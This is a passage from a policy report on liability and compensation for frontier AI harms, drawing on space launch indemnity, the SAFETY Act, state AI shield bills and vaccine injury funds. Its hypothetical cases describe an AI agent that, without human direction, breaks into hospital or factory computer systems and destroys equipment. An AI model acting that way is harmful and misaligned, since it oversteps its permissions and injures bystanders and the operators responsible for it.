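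Antitrust law might limit what the developers could agree on. American courts judge most cooperation between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass this test, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) gives more reason for doubt than Friedman implies. Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition.

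Developers could probably share incident reports or fund research together without much antitrust risk. An agreement to delay a new model, or to refuse insurance to a rival that released one, would be much more open to an antitrust challenge. Federal law partly exempts the business of insurance from antitrust rules if states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts and might not extend to decisions about releasing models. Congress could write a broader exemption, but someone outside the industry would then need to check that the largest developers were not using safety standards to keep smaller competitors out.

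## Government indemnity and legal shields for approved operators

Unlike reactor operators, which pool their risks, each American rocket company insures its own launches up to an amount that a regulator sets. The federal government promises to pay claims above that amount, up to a ceiling. Several AI bills would also protect companies that meet safety conditions, but would not provide public money for victims.

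### Why a state answers for private rockets

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state is absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight. This holds even if a private company launched the object, and the treaty sets no limit on the amount. If an American company's rocket fell on a Mexican town, Mexico could claim compensation from the United States government even if the company had been careful. The treaty doesn't cover harm to the launching state's own citizens, who must rely on domestic law. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) reports that Congress created the present scheme in 1988 partly because of these treaty duties.

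Canada made the first formal claim under the convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a large, thinly populated area. Nobody was hurt, but the search and cleanup cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million, leaving out costs such as salaries that it would have paid anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. That was little more than a fifth of what Canada had spent, although nobody disputed that the satellite was Soviet. The convention provides for a claims commission, but its decisions bind the two states only if both agree, so Canada had little choice but to negotiate.

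Britain requires its launch companies to reimburse the state for claims arising from their flights. This liability used to be potentially unlimited. Since February 2026, every license has had to cap what the operator owes, according to European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight*.

No comparable treaty makes a state pay for harm its AI developers cause abroad. If an American model shut down Canadian hospitals, the victims would have to seek compensation from the developer. The United States therefore has one less reason to indemnify AI companies than it had for rocket companies.

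### Three tiers of payment

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and reentries. A licensed company must carry insurance, or put money in escrow, to cover outsiders' claims up to the "maximum probable loss," the largest loss that the FAA reasonably expects from the flight. The requirement cannot exceed $500 million, or the most insurance available on the world market at a reasonable cost if that is less. A separate requirement of up to $100 million covers government property, such as a federal launch site. The policy must also protect the company's contractors and customers, and the government (FAA, 2021).

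In the second tier, the government pays claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated this ceiling at $3.1 billion in 2017, and inflation since then would bring it to roughly $4 billion. The company, or whoever else is legally liable, pays anything above the ceiling.

Suppose the FAA requires a launch company to carry $200 million of insurance, and its rocket causes $3 billion of harm. The insurer pays $200 million, the government pays $2.8 billion, and the company pays nothing beyond its premium. If the harm were $10 billion, the government would pay about $4 billion and the company would owe the remaining $5.8 billion. A company with $1 billion in assets would lose all of them in the larger accident but none to claims in the smaller one. Without the indemnity, either accident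 would take everything it had. The government charges no fee for this cover, though a fee based on risk would give the company some reason to be safer.

A company loses the protection for harm caused by its own willful misconduct, but not for harm caused by carelessness. Under the regulation *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* (eCFR), the government pays from the first dollar once the required policy period has ended, or if insurers usually exclude a risk and nobody sells cover for it at a reasonable rate. Legislators who copied the second condition into an AI law could make taxpayers the main insurer, because many insurers are already seeking permission to exclude AI.

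In exchange for carrying this risk, the government decides who may fly. The FAA reviews the safety of each proposed operation, can suspend or revoke a license, and can fine a company up to $100,000 a day for each violation. These fines are small for a large company; in 2024 the FAA proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX over two launches. Its power to refuse a license matters more. By June 2025 it had issued eight licenses under its new rules and denied one. But Congress has told the FAA to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" the industry, which may make it reluctant to refuse.

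### How the FAA calculates the maximum probable loss

Under eCFR's *Definitions*, the threshold for harm to outsiders is a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the insurance must cover any loss at least that likely, up to the statutory limit. The threshold is 1 in 100,000 for government property and for government staff involved in the launch.

The FAA describes a calculation with four main steps:

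1. A computer simulates thousands of accidents, covering the times at which the vehicle could fail and the ways it could behave afterwards.
2. For each accident, the program estimates where the fragments would land, how many people they would kill or seriously injure, and how likely that accident is.
3. The program adds up these probabilities to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.
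4. The FAA takes the largest number of casualties that meets the threshold, multiplies it by $3 million and adds an estimate of property damage.

In symbols, if *N* is the largest number for which the chance of *N* or more casualties is at least 1 in 10 million:

maximum probable loss = *N* × $3 million + property damage

Suppose a launch has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing at least 20 casualties and a 1 in 10 million chance of causing at least 50. *N* is then 50, and the company needs $150 million of insurance plus an amount for property. The FAA's safety review uses the average number of casualties per launch, which would be close to zero here and provide almost no information about such an accident.

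The FAA's earlier method was much cruder. Staff estimated the area where debris would fall, multiplied it by the local population density, and multiplied the result by 1.5 to account for fires and collapsing buildings. They then added half the cost of the casualties for property damage. In 2012, GAO criticized this method as outdated and possibly unsound, and noted that no outside experts had reviewed it.

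The simulations addressed part of that criticism, but GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) found that the FAA had left other errors uncorrected. The FAA's old casualty estimates were probably too high, and correcting them tended to reduce the insurance that companies had to buy. But the agency kept its figure of $3 million per casualty, which was probably too low. That figure dates from 1988, and inflation alone would have raised it to more than $8 million by now. A study for the FAA suggested roughly doubling it, and the agency's industry advisers later supported $5 million. As of January 2025, officials were still deciding whether to change it.

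The $500 million limit on required insurance doesn't rise with inflation, but the ceiling on government indemnity does. Inflation has therefore shifted risk from companies to taxpayers without a vote in Congress.

GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) added that the FAA had changed its method without checking whether the probability thresholds still divided the risk fairly. In March 2024 an FAA committee that included members from aerospace companies and insurers recommended a threshold of 1 in 1 million for outsiders. In the example above, this would cut the insurance for casualties from $150 million to $60 million and leave the government to cover the difference. GAO still listed its recommendation on the thresholds as open in 2026.

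An AI regulator could not use this method without changes. Falling debris follows known physics, and there is a limit to the damage even a large rocket can do. Nobody can yet simulate with similar confidence everything an autonomous agent might do. The FAA's rules are also limited to bodily injury and damage to tangible property, so they would exclude stolen data and most of the sales that shops lose when a payment network fails.

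Even a perfect estimate of the maximum probable loss would leave most of the damage from a very large accident uncompensated. In the earlier example of a $50 billion accident, the firm's maximum probable loss is at least $50 billion, but the launch rules would require no more than $500 million of insurance, and less if the market offered less. The government would add about $4 billion, and the firm would contribute its $1 billion in assets. Victims would receive at most $5.5 billion, or 11 percent of their losses.

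### Waivers, appropriations and the record so far

Launch companies, their customers and their contractors must agree not to sue one another over a failed flight. If a rocket explodes with a satellite aboard, the satellite's owner bears the loss or claims on its own insurance, even if the launch company was careless. These cross-waivers prevent lawsuits between participants from using up insurance that outsiders might need. They also let a small parts supplier join a launch without risking a claim for the whole satellite.

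Outsiders sign no waiver and can sue any of the participants, but the launch law doesn't make anyone strictly liable to them. Their claims depend on ordinary injury law, which varies by state. A California appeals court imposed strict liability for damage from a rocket motor test in *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion* (1967), but courts elsewhere might require proof of negligence.

The second tier also depends on Congress. The U.S. Code's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* (2023) allows payment only if Congress has already provided the money or passes a new law to pay the claims. After an accident, the company would warn the FAA that claims were likely to exceed its insurance. The FAA would draft a compensation plan, and the president would submit it to Congress for a vote. If Congress refused, the company would still owe the money, and victims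 could collect whatever the company had. Victims of a nuclear accident with damages above the Price-Anderson cap would also depend on a vote in Congress, but they could not collect the excess from the operator.

Congress created the indemnity to help a young industry and set an expiry date, which lawmakers have since postponed many times, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*. SpaceNews reports that the December 2024 defense bill extended the indemnity through September 2028. The industry is no longer young, with American companies carrying out 154 launches in 2024, nearly 60 percent of the world's total.

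*Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) reported from GAO's review that the government had not yet had to pay a claim under its launch indemnity. Researchers on a study of casualty costs that the FAA commissioned in 2015 had no cases to examine, because no launch or reentry had caused a casualty among outsiders. In January 2025 a SpaceX Starship broke up and dropped debris on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, but the FAA knew of only minor damage to one vehicle.

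Licensing probably contributed to this record, but the record can't show how likely a disaster is. The FAA licensed about 676 launches and reentries from 1989 to 2023. Even if each had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident too large for its insurance, which is 10,000 times the FAA's threshold, there would have been about a 50% chance of seeing no such accident.

### The SAFETY Act of 2002

After the September 11 attacks, companies that sold security technology feared that victims of a future attack would sue them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which lets a company ask the Department of Homeland Security to review and approve an anti-terrorism product. The department sets the amount of liability insurance the company must carry, and the company owes no more than that amount if the product fails in a terrorist attack. Legislators could use the act as a precedent for protecting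 approved AI products.

A higher level of approval, called certification, creates a presumption that the seller owes nothing. Plaintiffs can overcome it only by proving that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in submitting information to the department. The act provides no public money for victims at either level.

Courts have had little chance to interpret the act. In 2017 a gunman firing from an MGM Resorts hotel in Las Vegas killed 60 people at a concert. MGM, which had hired a security company with certified services, sued more than 1,000 victims in 2018, asking judges to rule that the act protected it. MGM settled the victims' claims for $800 million, mostly paid by its insurers, before any court had decided the question.

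### Four AI proposals

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), is the broadest of the AI liability shields. It would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

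To qualify for the shield, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol must describe how the developer tests for risks and reduces them, but the bill sets no minimum level of safety and doesn't require anyone to approve the protocol. The protocol must also cover how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but the shield doesn't depend on following the protocol after release. A developer can skip the publication requirements if it sees no material difference in risk between the new model and one it has already evaluated.

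The shield applies only to the largest accidents, so developers could owe less for causing more harm. A careless developer could owe $900 million for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1 billion. The ARCH Act would instead make developers strictly liable once the harm was large enough.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, while critics called it unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill stalled on May 22, 2026, when the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee after several deadline extensions, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Legislators instead passed a bill that requires large frontier developers to publish safety information and undergo yearly outside audits. State officials would enforce it, and private parties would have no right to sue under it, according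 to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers a much narrower set of cases. It would give a developer immunity when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior and a description of how it tested the model. It would also have to warn professionals about known failures and update these documents within 30 days of finding a serious new failure. A developer that acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct would lose the immunity.

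The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from claims by third parties as well as by professionals' clients. If an engineer relied on a faulty AI calculation and a bridge collapsed, injured drivers could sue the engineer but not the developer. The bill would not apply to an agent that broke into a hospital's computers on its own, because no professional would be using it for a client. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

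The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have the state attorney general license independent organizations to verify that AI models keep particular risks at an acceptable level. Verification would be voluntary for developers. If a verified model then caused injury or property damage through one of those risks, courts would presume that the defendant was not liable.

A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. It would have to show that the defendant had been reckless, misled the verifier, hidden a new risk, ignored a required correction or broken a similar obligation, and that this had caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough. The bill had three committee hearings in March 2026, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists none after that. Witnesses in favor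 included Gregory Allen and Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored Allen's CSIS paper.

Connecticut has enacted a weaker version, *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), which sets up a pilot program with at most five verification organizations. A developer sued for injury or property damage may show the court that its model was verified for the risk in question, but the act doesn't require the court to presume anything from this. Developers that acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction cannot use the evidence, and no developer can use it as a defense against state enforcement actions. A summary of an earlier version of the act gave the pilot's starting date as July 1, 2027 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pilot ends on June 30, 2030.

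### The same accident under each rule

Suppose an AI agent, without human direction, breaks into the controls of several factories and destroys $2 billion of equipment. The developer was careless but not reckless and has $1 billion in assets. It carries only the insurance the law requires, which is $300 million under the first two special rules below and nothing under the others.

| Rule | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Taxpayers pay | Victims bear |
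|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing negligence law | $0 | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |
| Indemnity like the launch law's | $300 million | $0 | $1.7 billion | $0 |
| Cap like the SAFETY Act's | $300 million | $0 | $0 | $1.7 billion |
| Illinois SB 3444, conditions met | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 billion |
| Ohio HB 628, presumption not overcome | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 billion |
| Connecticut pilot, negligence still proved | $0 | $1 billion | $0 | $1 billion |

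The launch-style result depends on Congress voting for the money. Victims might recover some of their losses from their own insurers or from the business running the agent. The RISE Act would not apply.

Under the launch law, taxpayers would pay most of the damages the developer could have paid itself, as well as those it could not have afforded. The Illinois and Ohio bills would remove the developer's liability for the same damages without providing another source of compensation. The developer would pay no damages in any of these three cases, but the launch law would require it to buy insurance and hold a license.

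### Do shields make developers safer?

Supporters of shields argue that uncertainty about liability slows the use of valuable technology, and that a clear standard lets developers know what they must do. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that the RISE Act is not blanket immunity, since developers must disclose information and professionals must still check an AI system's output. Relying on that check is reasonable when the professional can spot the error. It works less well for a hidden flaw that only the developer could have found. A doctor who missed such a flaw may have taken reasonable care, and then an injured patient could recover from neither the doctor nor the developer.

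A legal shield can also reward precautions that no law requires. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note* points out that developers may seek verification because it protects them from lawsuits. Negligence law also rewards care, but verification would settle what counts as reasonable care before an accident, rather than leaving a jury to decide in hindsight.

But a shield is worth no more to a developer than the liability it removes. The firm with $1 billion in assets would not spend $10 million on a precaution to obtain a shield worth $1 million, but a firm with $15 billion would, because its shield would be worth $15 million. Shields therefore give the weakest incentive to the companies least able to pay for a disaster, unless the law also makes them carry insurance.

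The conditions for protection matter just as much. Almost any developer could afford to publish the documents that Illinois SB 3444 requires. The firm with $15 billion in assets might then stop buying the $10 million precaution, because leaving it out would make the firm liable only if a court considered the omission reckless. Ohio's conditions could be much more demanding, since a verifier would set measurable targets and keep checking the model. The protection would also cover only risks the verifier had examined, so a developer would still face ordinary liability for kinds of harm nobody had thought to test for.

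Much would depend on how strict the verifiers were. Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's license if a model it approved caused the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent, although the verifier might get a chance to correct the problem first. Losing its license could destroy its business, so it would have good reason to be strict. But developers could choose among verifiers and might prefer a lenient one. A verifier that approved a dangerous model would also owe victims nothing under the bill.

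Supporters of launch indemnity also argued that US rocket companies had to compete with foreign ones protected by their own governments. AI developers can make a similar argument about China, but it is a better reason to limit what a company pays than to leave injured people with nothing. Congress could protect the industry and still provide for victims, as it did when it gave vaccine makers legal protection and set up a compensation fund.

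## Compensation funds in place of lawsuits: the vaccine model

Since 1988, most Americans injured by a routine vaccine have had to apply to a public fund before they can sue the manufacturer. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and the money comes from a small tax on each dose. Congress chose this arrangement ten years after a national vaccination campaign nearly collapsed because insurers would not cover it.

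### The swine flu program of 1976

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a strain of flu that scientists feared would cause a pandemic. The federal government decided to vaccinate the whole population and asked four companies, including Merck, to make 200 million doses. On April 8, Merck's main insurer warned that covering the vaccine was not feasible "at virtually any price." On June 25, an insurance lobbyist told health officials that all four manufacturers would lose their coverage within days. The companies then refused to bottle the vaccine until Congress protected them.

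In *Liability*, a chapter of their history of the program, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) found that insurers worried less about compensating injured people than about the cost of defending lawsuits. Some people would fall ill or die by coincidence soon after the shot, and insurers would have to fight those claims too. No earlier campaign had been large enough to show how many people would sue. The manufacturers had also noticed *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), in which a court upheld a $200,000 award for a baby who caught polio after receiving Wyeth's vaccine, although experts had testified that the vaccine was not the cause.

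Some people in the health department doubted that liability would drive companies out. One official pointed out that manufacturers had been leaving the vaccine business for years for other reasons. But the government could do little bargaining because it wanted the vaccine before winter. In August, Congress required anyone injured by the vaccine to claim against the United States instead of the companies. The government could still sue a manufacturer to recover what it had paid under certain conditions, such as if the manufacturer had been negligent (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

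The pandemic never came, but about 45 million people had the shot between October and mid-December. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal form of paralysis, and health officials found that it was more common among vaccinated people. They suspended the program on December 16. By then they knew of 532 cases and 32 deaths, according to *Lessons Learned from 1976 Swine Influenza Program*, a government review.

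Insurers were right to expect many claims. By October 1980, people had filed 3,965 claims and 1,384 lawsuits, with some overlap, according to GAO. Claimants had asked for about $3.5 billion, but the government had paid only about $13.2 million and had denied two-thirds of the claims. The final bill was higher, since 1,157 lawsuits were still pending. Claims that ended in a payment had taken an average of 611 days.

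The swine flu program moved liability to the government but left most of the ordinary legal questions unchanged. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, the government agreed not to contest fault, which left only causation in dispute. Causation could still be hard to determine. In *Padgett v. United States*, Judge Suttle had to decide whether a shot had caused paralysis that began 16 weeks later. GAO's *The Swine Flu Program* (1977) urged Congress to settle a national liability policy before the next campaign, but Congress took nine more years to do so.

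### Lawsuits and the 1986 Act

The next crisis concerned DTP, a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Alarming television programs in the early 1980s persuaded many parents that the vaccine had damaged their children's brains. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine lawsuits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but were filing more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

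This is better evidence than the nuclear industry's 1957 testimony that liability can drive companies out of a market, because these companies actually left. But they gave up very little revenue by leaving, as did the plastics suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers.

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986 to keep manufacturers in the market and to pay injured children faster than the courts did.

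### How the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program works

If a woman develops Guillain-Barré syndrome three weeks after a flu shot, the manufacturer has already paid a 75-cent excise tax on her dose into a trust fund. The tax is charged for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the tax on a shot against measles, mumps and rubella is $2.25.

Someone who claims a vaccine injury files a petition in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims against the secretary of health and human services. One of the court's eight special masters, officers who act much like judges, takes the case. Government doctors review the petitioner's medical records. Justice Department lawyers represent the secretary, and the manufacturer plays no part.

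Her easiest route is the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the injuries that the program presumes a vaccine caused if symptoms began within a set period. For Guillain-Barré syndrome after a seasonal flu shot, the period is 3 to 42 days. She qualifies, and the government can defeat the presumption only by proving that something else probably caused her illness.

If her symptoms had begun after 16 weeks, as John Padgett's did, she would have to prove causation herself. Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) lists what she would need:

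- a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury
- a logical sequence of cause and effect
- a plausible interval between the shot and the first symptoms

She would have to show only that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause, which is the normal standard in a civil lawsuit.

If she wins, the fund pays her medical costs and lost earnings without an overall limit. But it pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, and a fixed $250,000 for a death, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA 2025), which helps run the program. Congress has not changed either amount since 1986, although prices have roughly tripled. The fund also pays her lawyer, usually even if she loses, provided she had a reasonable basis for the claim. The lawyer cannot charge her anything more.

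After the judgment, the claimant can accept it and give up her right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and sue. She can also withdraw and sue if the special master has not ruled within 240 days.

*Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* made the option of suing the manufacturer much less useful. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP shot in 1992. Her parents petitioned for compensation in 1995, a month after the government had removed her seizure disorder from the Vaccine Injury Table, and lost. They then sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. The 1986 Act bars claims over "unavoidable" side effects if the vaccine was properly made and carried proper warnings. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that this bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. The majority reasoned that otherwise a plaintiff could always propose a different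 design, and no side effect would be unavoidable.

People can still sue over a contaminated batch or a missing warning, but not over a manufacturer's failure to develop a safer vaccine. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that nobody would then make sure manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. The majority answered that federal regulators and the Act's safety monitoring would do so.

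### What the fund has paid

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) counts 30,096 petitions from 1988 to August 1, 2026. The program had decided 26,670 of them and compensated almost exactly half. It had spent about $5.7 billion, of which $5 billion went to injured people and their families and $650 million to lawyers' fees and costs. For petitions filed since 2006, HRSA's figures work out to about two awards per million doses distributed.

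That half-and-half split averages over a large change in the share of petitions paid. The program dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012 alone, mostly from parents who blamed vaccines for autism, after special masters examined the evidence and found no link. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, found that the program paid about 85 percent of the petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025. One reason is that the government added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the table in 2017, and these are easier to prove and cheaper to compensate. The average award fell from about $780,000 in 1998 to $138,000 in 2025.

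About 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The awards are therefore a poor guide to how often vaccines do harm, but they show how a fund can pay people without resolving every scientific dispute.

The program has been cheaper to run than the nuclear insurance pool, which spent more than twice as much on legal and other expenses as on compensation. Lawyers have cost the vaccine fund 13 cents for each dollar it has awarded, not counting the government's own lawyers and doctors, but that cost is rising and reached 45 cents in 2025. Decisions take two to three years on average. In September 2025, more than 3,400 petitions were pending, or about 425 for each of the eight special masters, the most the law allows.

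A lack of money does not constrain the program. Its trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organization. That year, the fund earned more from interest ($169 million) than from the vaccine tax ($131 million).

### Pressure on the injury table

The health secretary can change the table. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the secretary since 2025, had campaigned against vaccines for years before taking the post. In 2025 he accused the program of "inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption," without giving evidence, and promised to overhaul it. He has argued that it should cover more conditions, including autism, and KFF reports that some of his allies want to add as many as 300.

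At the average award for 2025, the trust fund could pay about 34,000 more people. About 1 in 31 American eight-year-olds has an autism diagnosis. At that rate, more than 100,000 children born each year would be diagnosed. Adding autism to the Vaccine Injury Table could therefore bankrupt the fund, even though there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause autism.

Before the secretary can change the table, an advisory commission must have at least 90 days to comment and the public another 180, and opponents could challenge the result in court. But the table has already changed with the party in power. In January 2021, officials issued a rule removing shoulder injuries, and their successors rescinded the rule.

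In October 2026 the table still covered 14 injuries and 16 types of vaccine. That month Kennedy began a department-wide effort to document health problems after vaccination, including a new clinic to treat and study patients who report them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. In January the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its list of vaccines recommended for all children, but a federal court blocked key parts of the changes in March. A recommendation for routine use is one of the conditions for adding a vaccine to the program, so a shorter list could keep future vaccines out.

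Other reformers want to raise the limits on damages, appoint more special masters and cover COVID-19 vaccines. A bill that would have done all three failed to advance in the 2022–2023 session.

### The program for pandemic products

People who blame a COVID-19 vaccine for an injury must use a different scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 created it and protects companies from most lawsuits over vaccines, drugs and other products they make for a declared public health emergency. Congress feared that companies would otherwise refuse to make these products, as in 1976. Both schemes are no-fault, but they have little else in common.

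| | Routine vaccines | Pandemic products |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to two courts | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Proof of causation | A table injury, or more likely than not | "Compelling, reliable, valid" evidence of direct causation, or a table injury where a table exists |
| Deadline | Three years after the first symptom | One year after receiving the product |
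| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyers | The fund usually pays | The claimant pays |
| Source of money | A tax on each dose | Annual votes in Congress |
| Lawsuits against the manufacturer | Possible afterwards, on narrow grounds | Only for willful misconduct |
| Decided claims found eligible | 50 percent | 1.9 percent |

By June 1, 2026, the pandemic program had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Of the decided claims, 7,407 involved COVID-19 products, and the program found 109 of those eligible.

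About 73 percent of the denials were for missing a deadline or not sending in medical records, mistakes that a lawyer would often have prevented. Even among claims decided on the medical evidence, the program found only about 8 percent eligible.

KFF found that about three-quarters of the payments were under $10,000. Three large ones, of $5.9 million, $2.3 million and $1.8 million, made up most of the roughly $13 million the program had paid. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome after a 2009 flu vaccine. The program pays only for medical bills and lost income that nobody else has covered, and nothing for the paralysis itself, so a payment this small may mean that the patient had good insurance.

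### Why the two schemes differ so much

Part of the gap may be due to claims for illnesses the vaccine did not cause. Hundreds of millions of people had a COVID-19 vaccine, and many will have fallen ill afterwards by coincidence. The approval rate alone does not show how many deserving people the program has turned away.

The rest comes from how Congress designed the schemes. In 1986 families were already suing manufacturers, and some were winning, so Congress had to offer them a decent substitute for suing. In 2005 it was mostly protecting companies from lawsuits over products that did not exist yet, so there were no victims to bargain with. The government also has a reason not to be too stingy with routine vaccine awards, because people who dislike their award can still sue in some cases, whereas victims of a pandemic product almost never can.

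New products also have no record of side effects. The government has issued no injury table for COVID-19 vaccines, so each claimant must prove causation individually and to a higher standard.

The pandemic program was also unprepared for so many claims. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) reported that it received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 related to COVID-19. Officials told GAO that they had lacked staff, modern computer systems and, until 2022, enough money to process and pay claims. The fund for routine vaccines had billions of dollars set aside, while the pandemic program had to ask Congress for money after the injuries had begun.

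Critics want to move COVID-19 vaccines into the older program, which would take an act of Congress. That program would probably treat victims better, but its eight special masters would have to handle about 11,000 more claims by themselves unless Congress also gave them help.

### Funds for automated vehicles and AI

The most developed proposal of this kind for autonomous machines concerns cars. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin suggest replacing most lawsuits over crashes with a fund paid for by manufacturers, once highly automated vehicles are common. The fund would compensate anyone physically injured in a crash arising from the operation of such a vehicle, and victims would not have to show that the software was defective.

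A compensation fund would save a great deal of expense. In a lawsuit over a broken leg, expert witnesses on a self-driving car's software could easily cost more than the injury. Causation is also usually simple to establish, because the car's sensors have probably recorded whether it hit the victim.

For AI in general, Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi proposed "guarantee schemes" in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (2020). The industry would provide at least part of the money, and the schemes would pay claims that are extremely hard or impossible to win in court, especially for harm nobody could have foreseen. This would help the first victims of a new kind of AI accident, whom negligence law tends to leave out.

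Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues for considering pooled compensation because AI harms often cross borders. A patient in one country may get dangerous advice from a chatbot that a local company built on an American model, and it is unclear which courts could hold the American developer responsible. A shared fund could pay the patient without first settling that question. Tran draws on vaccine compensation schemes but deliberately does not propose a design, partly because rival governments are unlikely to agree on one.

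Tran also doubts that taxpayers should underwrite private technology that does not clearly benefit the public as vaccination does. Vaccinated people help protect others, and the government urges people to get vaccinated, so it has an obligation to the few who are injured. Bystanders injured by an AI agent have at least as strong a claim to compensation, but mainly from the developer. A levy on developers would resolve this objection if it raised enough to pay the victims.

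### What would not carry over

The injury table works because millions of people receive the same product and some of them develop the same illness. In 1976, health officials could compare rates of paralysis among people who had and had not received the swine flu vaccine. A similar comparison would be hard to make for a frontier model, because developers replace their models every few months and one model might do harm in unrelated ways, such as by giving bad medical advice, helping to empty a bank account and breaking into a factory's computers. New AI systems would start out much as COVID-19 vaccines did, with no injury table and many disputed claims.

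A legislature could list events rather than injuries. It might presume that an AI agent caused a hospital's computer failure if logs recorded the agent entering the network without permission shortly before. Hugging Face could have relied on such a presumption, but its losses would not qualify under either vaccine program because both pay only for harm to people. The presumption would be useless if developers did not keep the logs or refused to hand them over.

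A vaccine fund also faces a steady stream of separate injuries, which a modest levy can cover. The trust fund's entire balance, built up over nearly four decades, would cover about 9 percent of a single $50 billion accident. The pandemic program's backlog suggests that victims would wait a long time for compensation if the fund were not ready.

More seriously, a flat levy does not reward anyone for being careful. A vaccine manufacturer pays 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, however many people the vaccine injures. The original tax was $4.56 on a dose of DTP and 6 cents on a dose of the version without the whooping cough component, which many parents blamed for injuries. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with the flat one, which is simpler to collect. Even the old rates depended on the type of vaccine rather than on who made it, so a company could not lower its tax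 by making a safer version of the same type.

This does limited harm with vaccines because the Food and Drug Administration must approve each one before anyone can sell it, and can take it off the market. American law has no equivalent for frontier models. If a levy replaced lawsuits and charged every developer the same rate, the risk of harming outsiders would give the firm with $1 billion in assets no financial reason to buy the $10 million precaution. An approved operator under the conditional shields would also lack that reason, but it would have had to meet conditions first.

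A levy could instead vary with each developer's safety record. This looks feasible for automated cars, because there would be enough crashes to compare manufacturers. There would be no such record for catastrophes, so someone would have to judge each developer's precautions directly.

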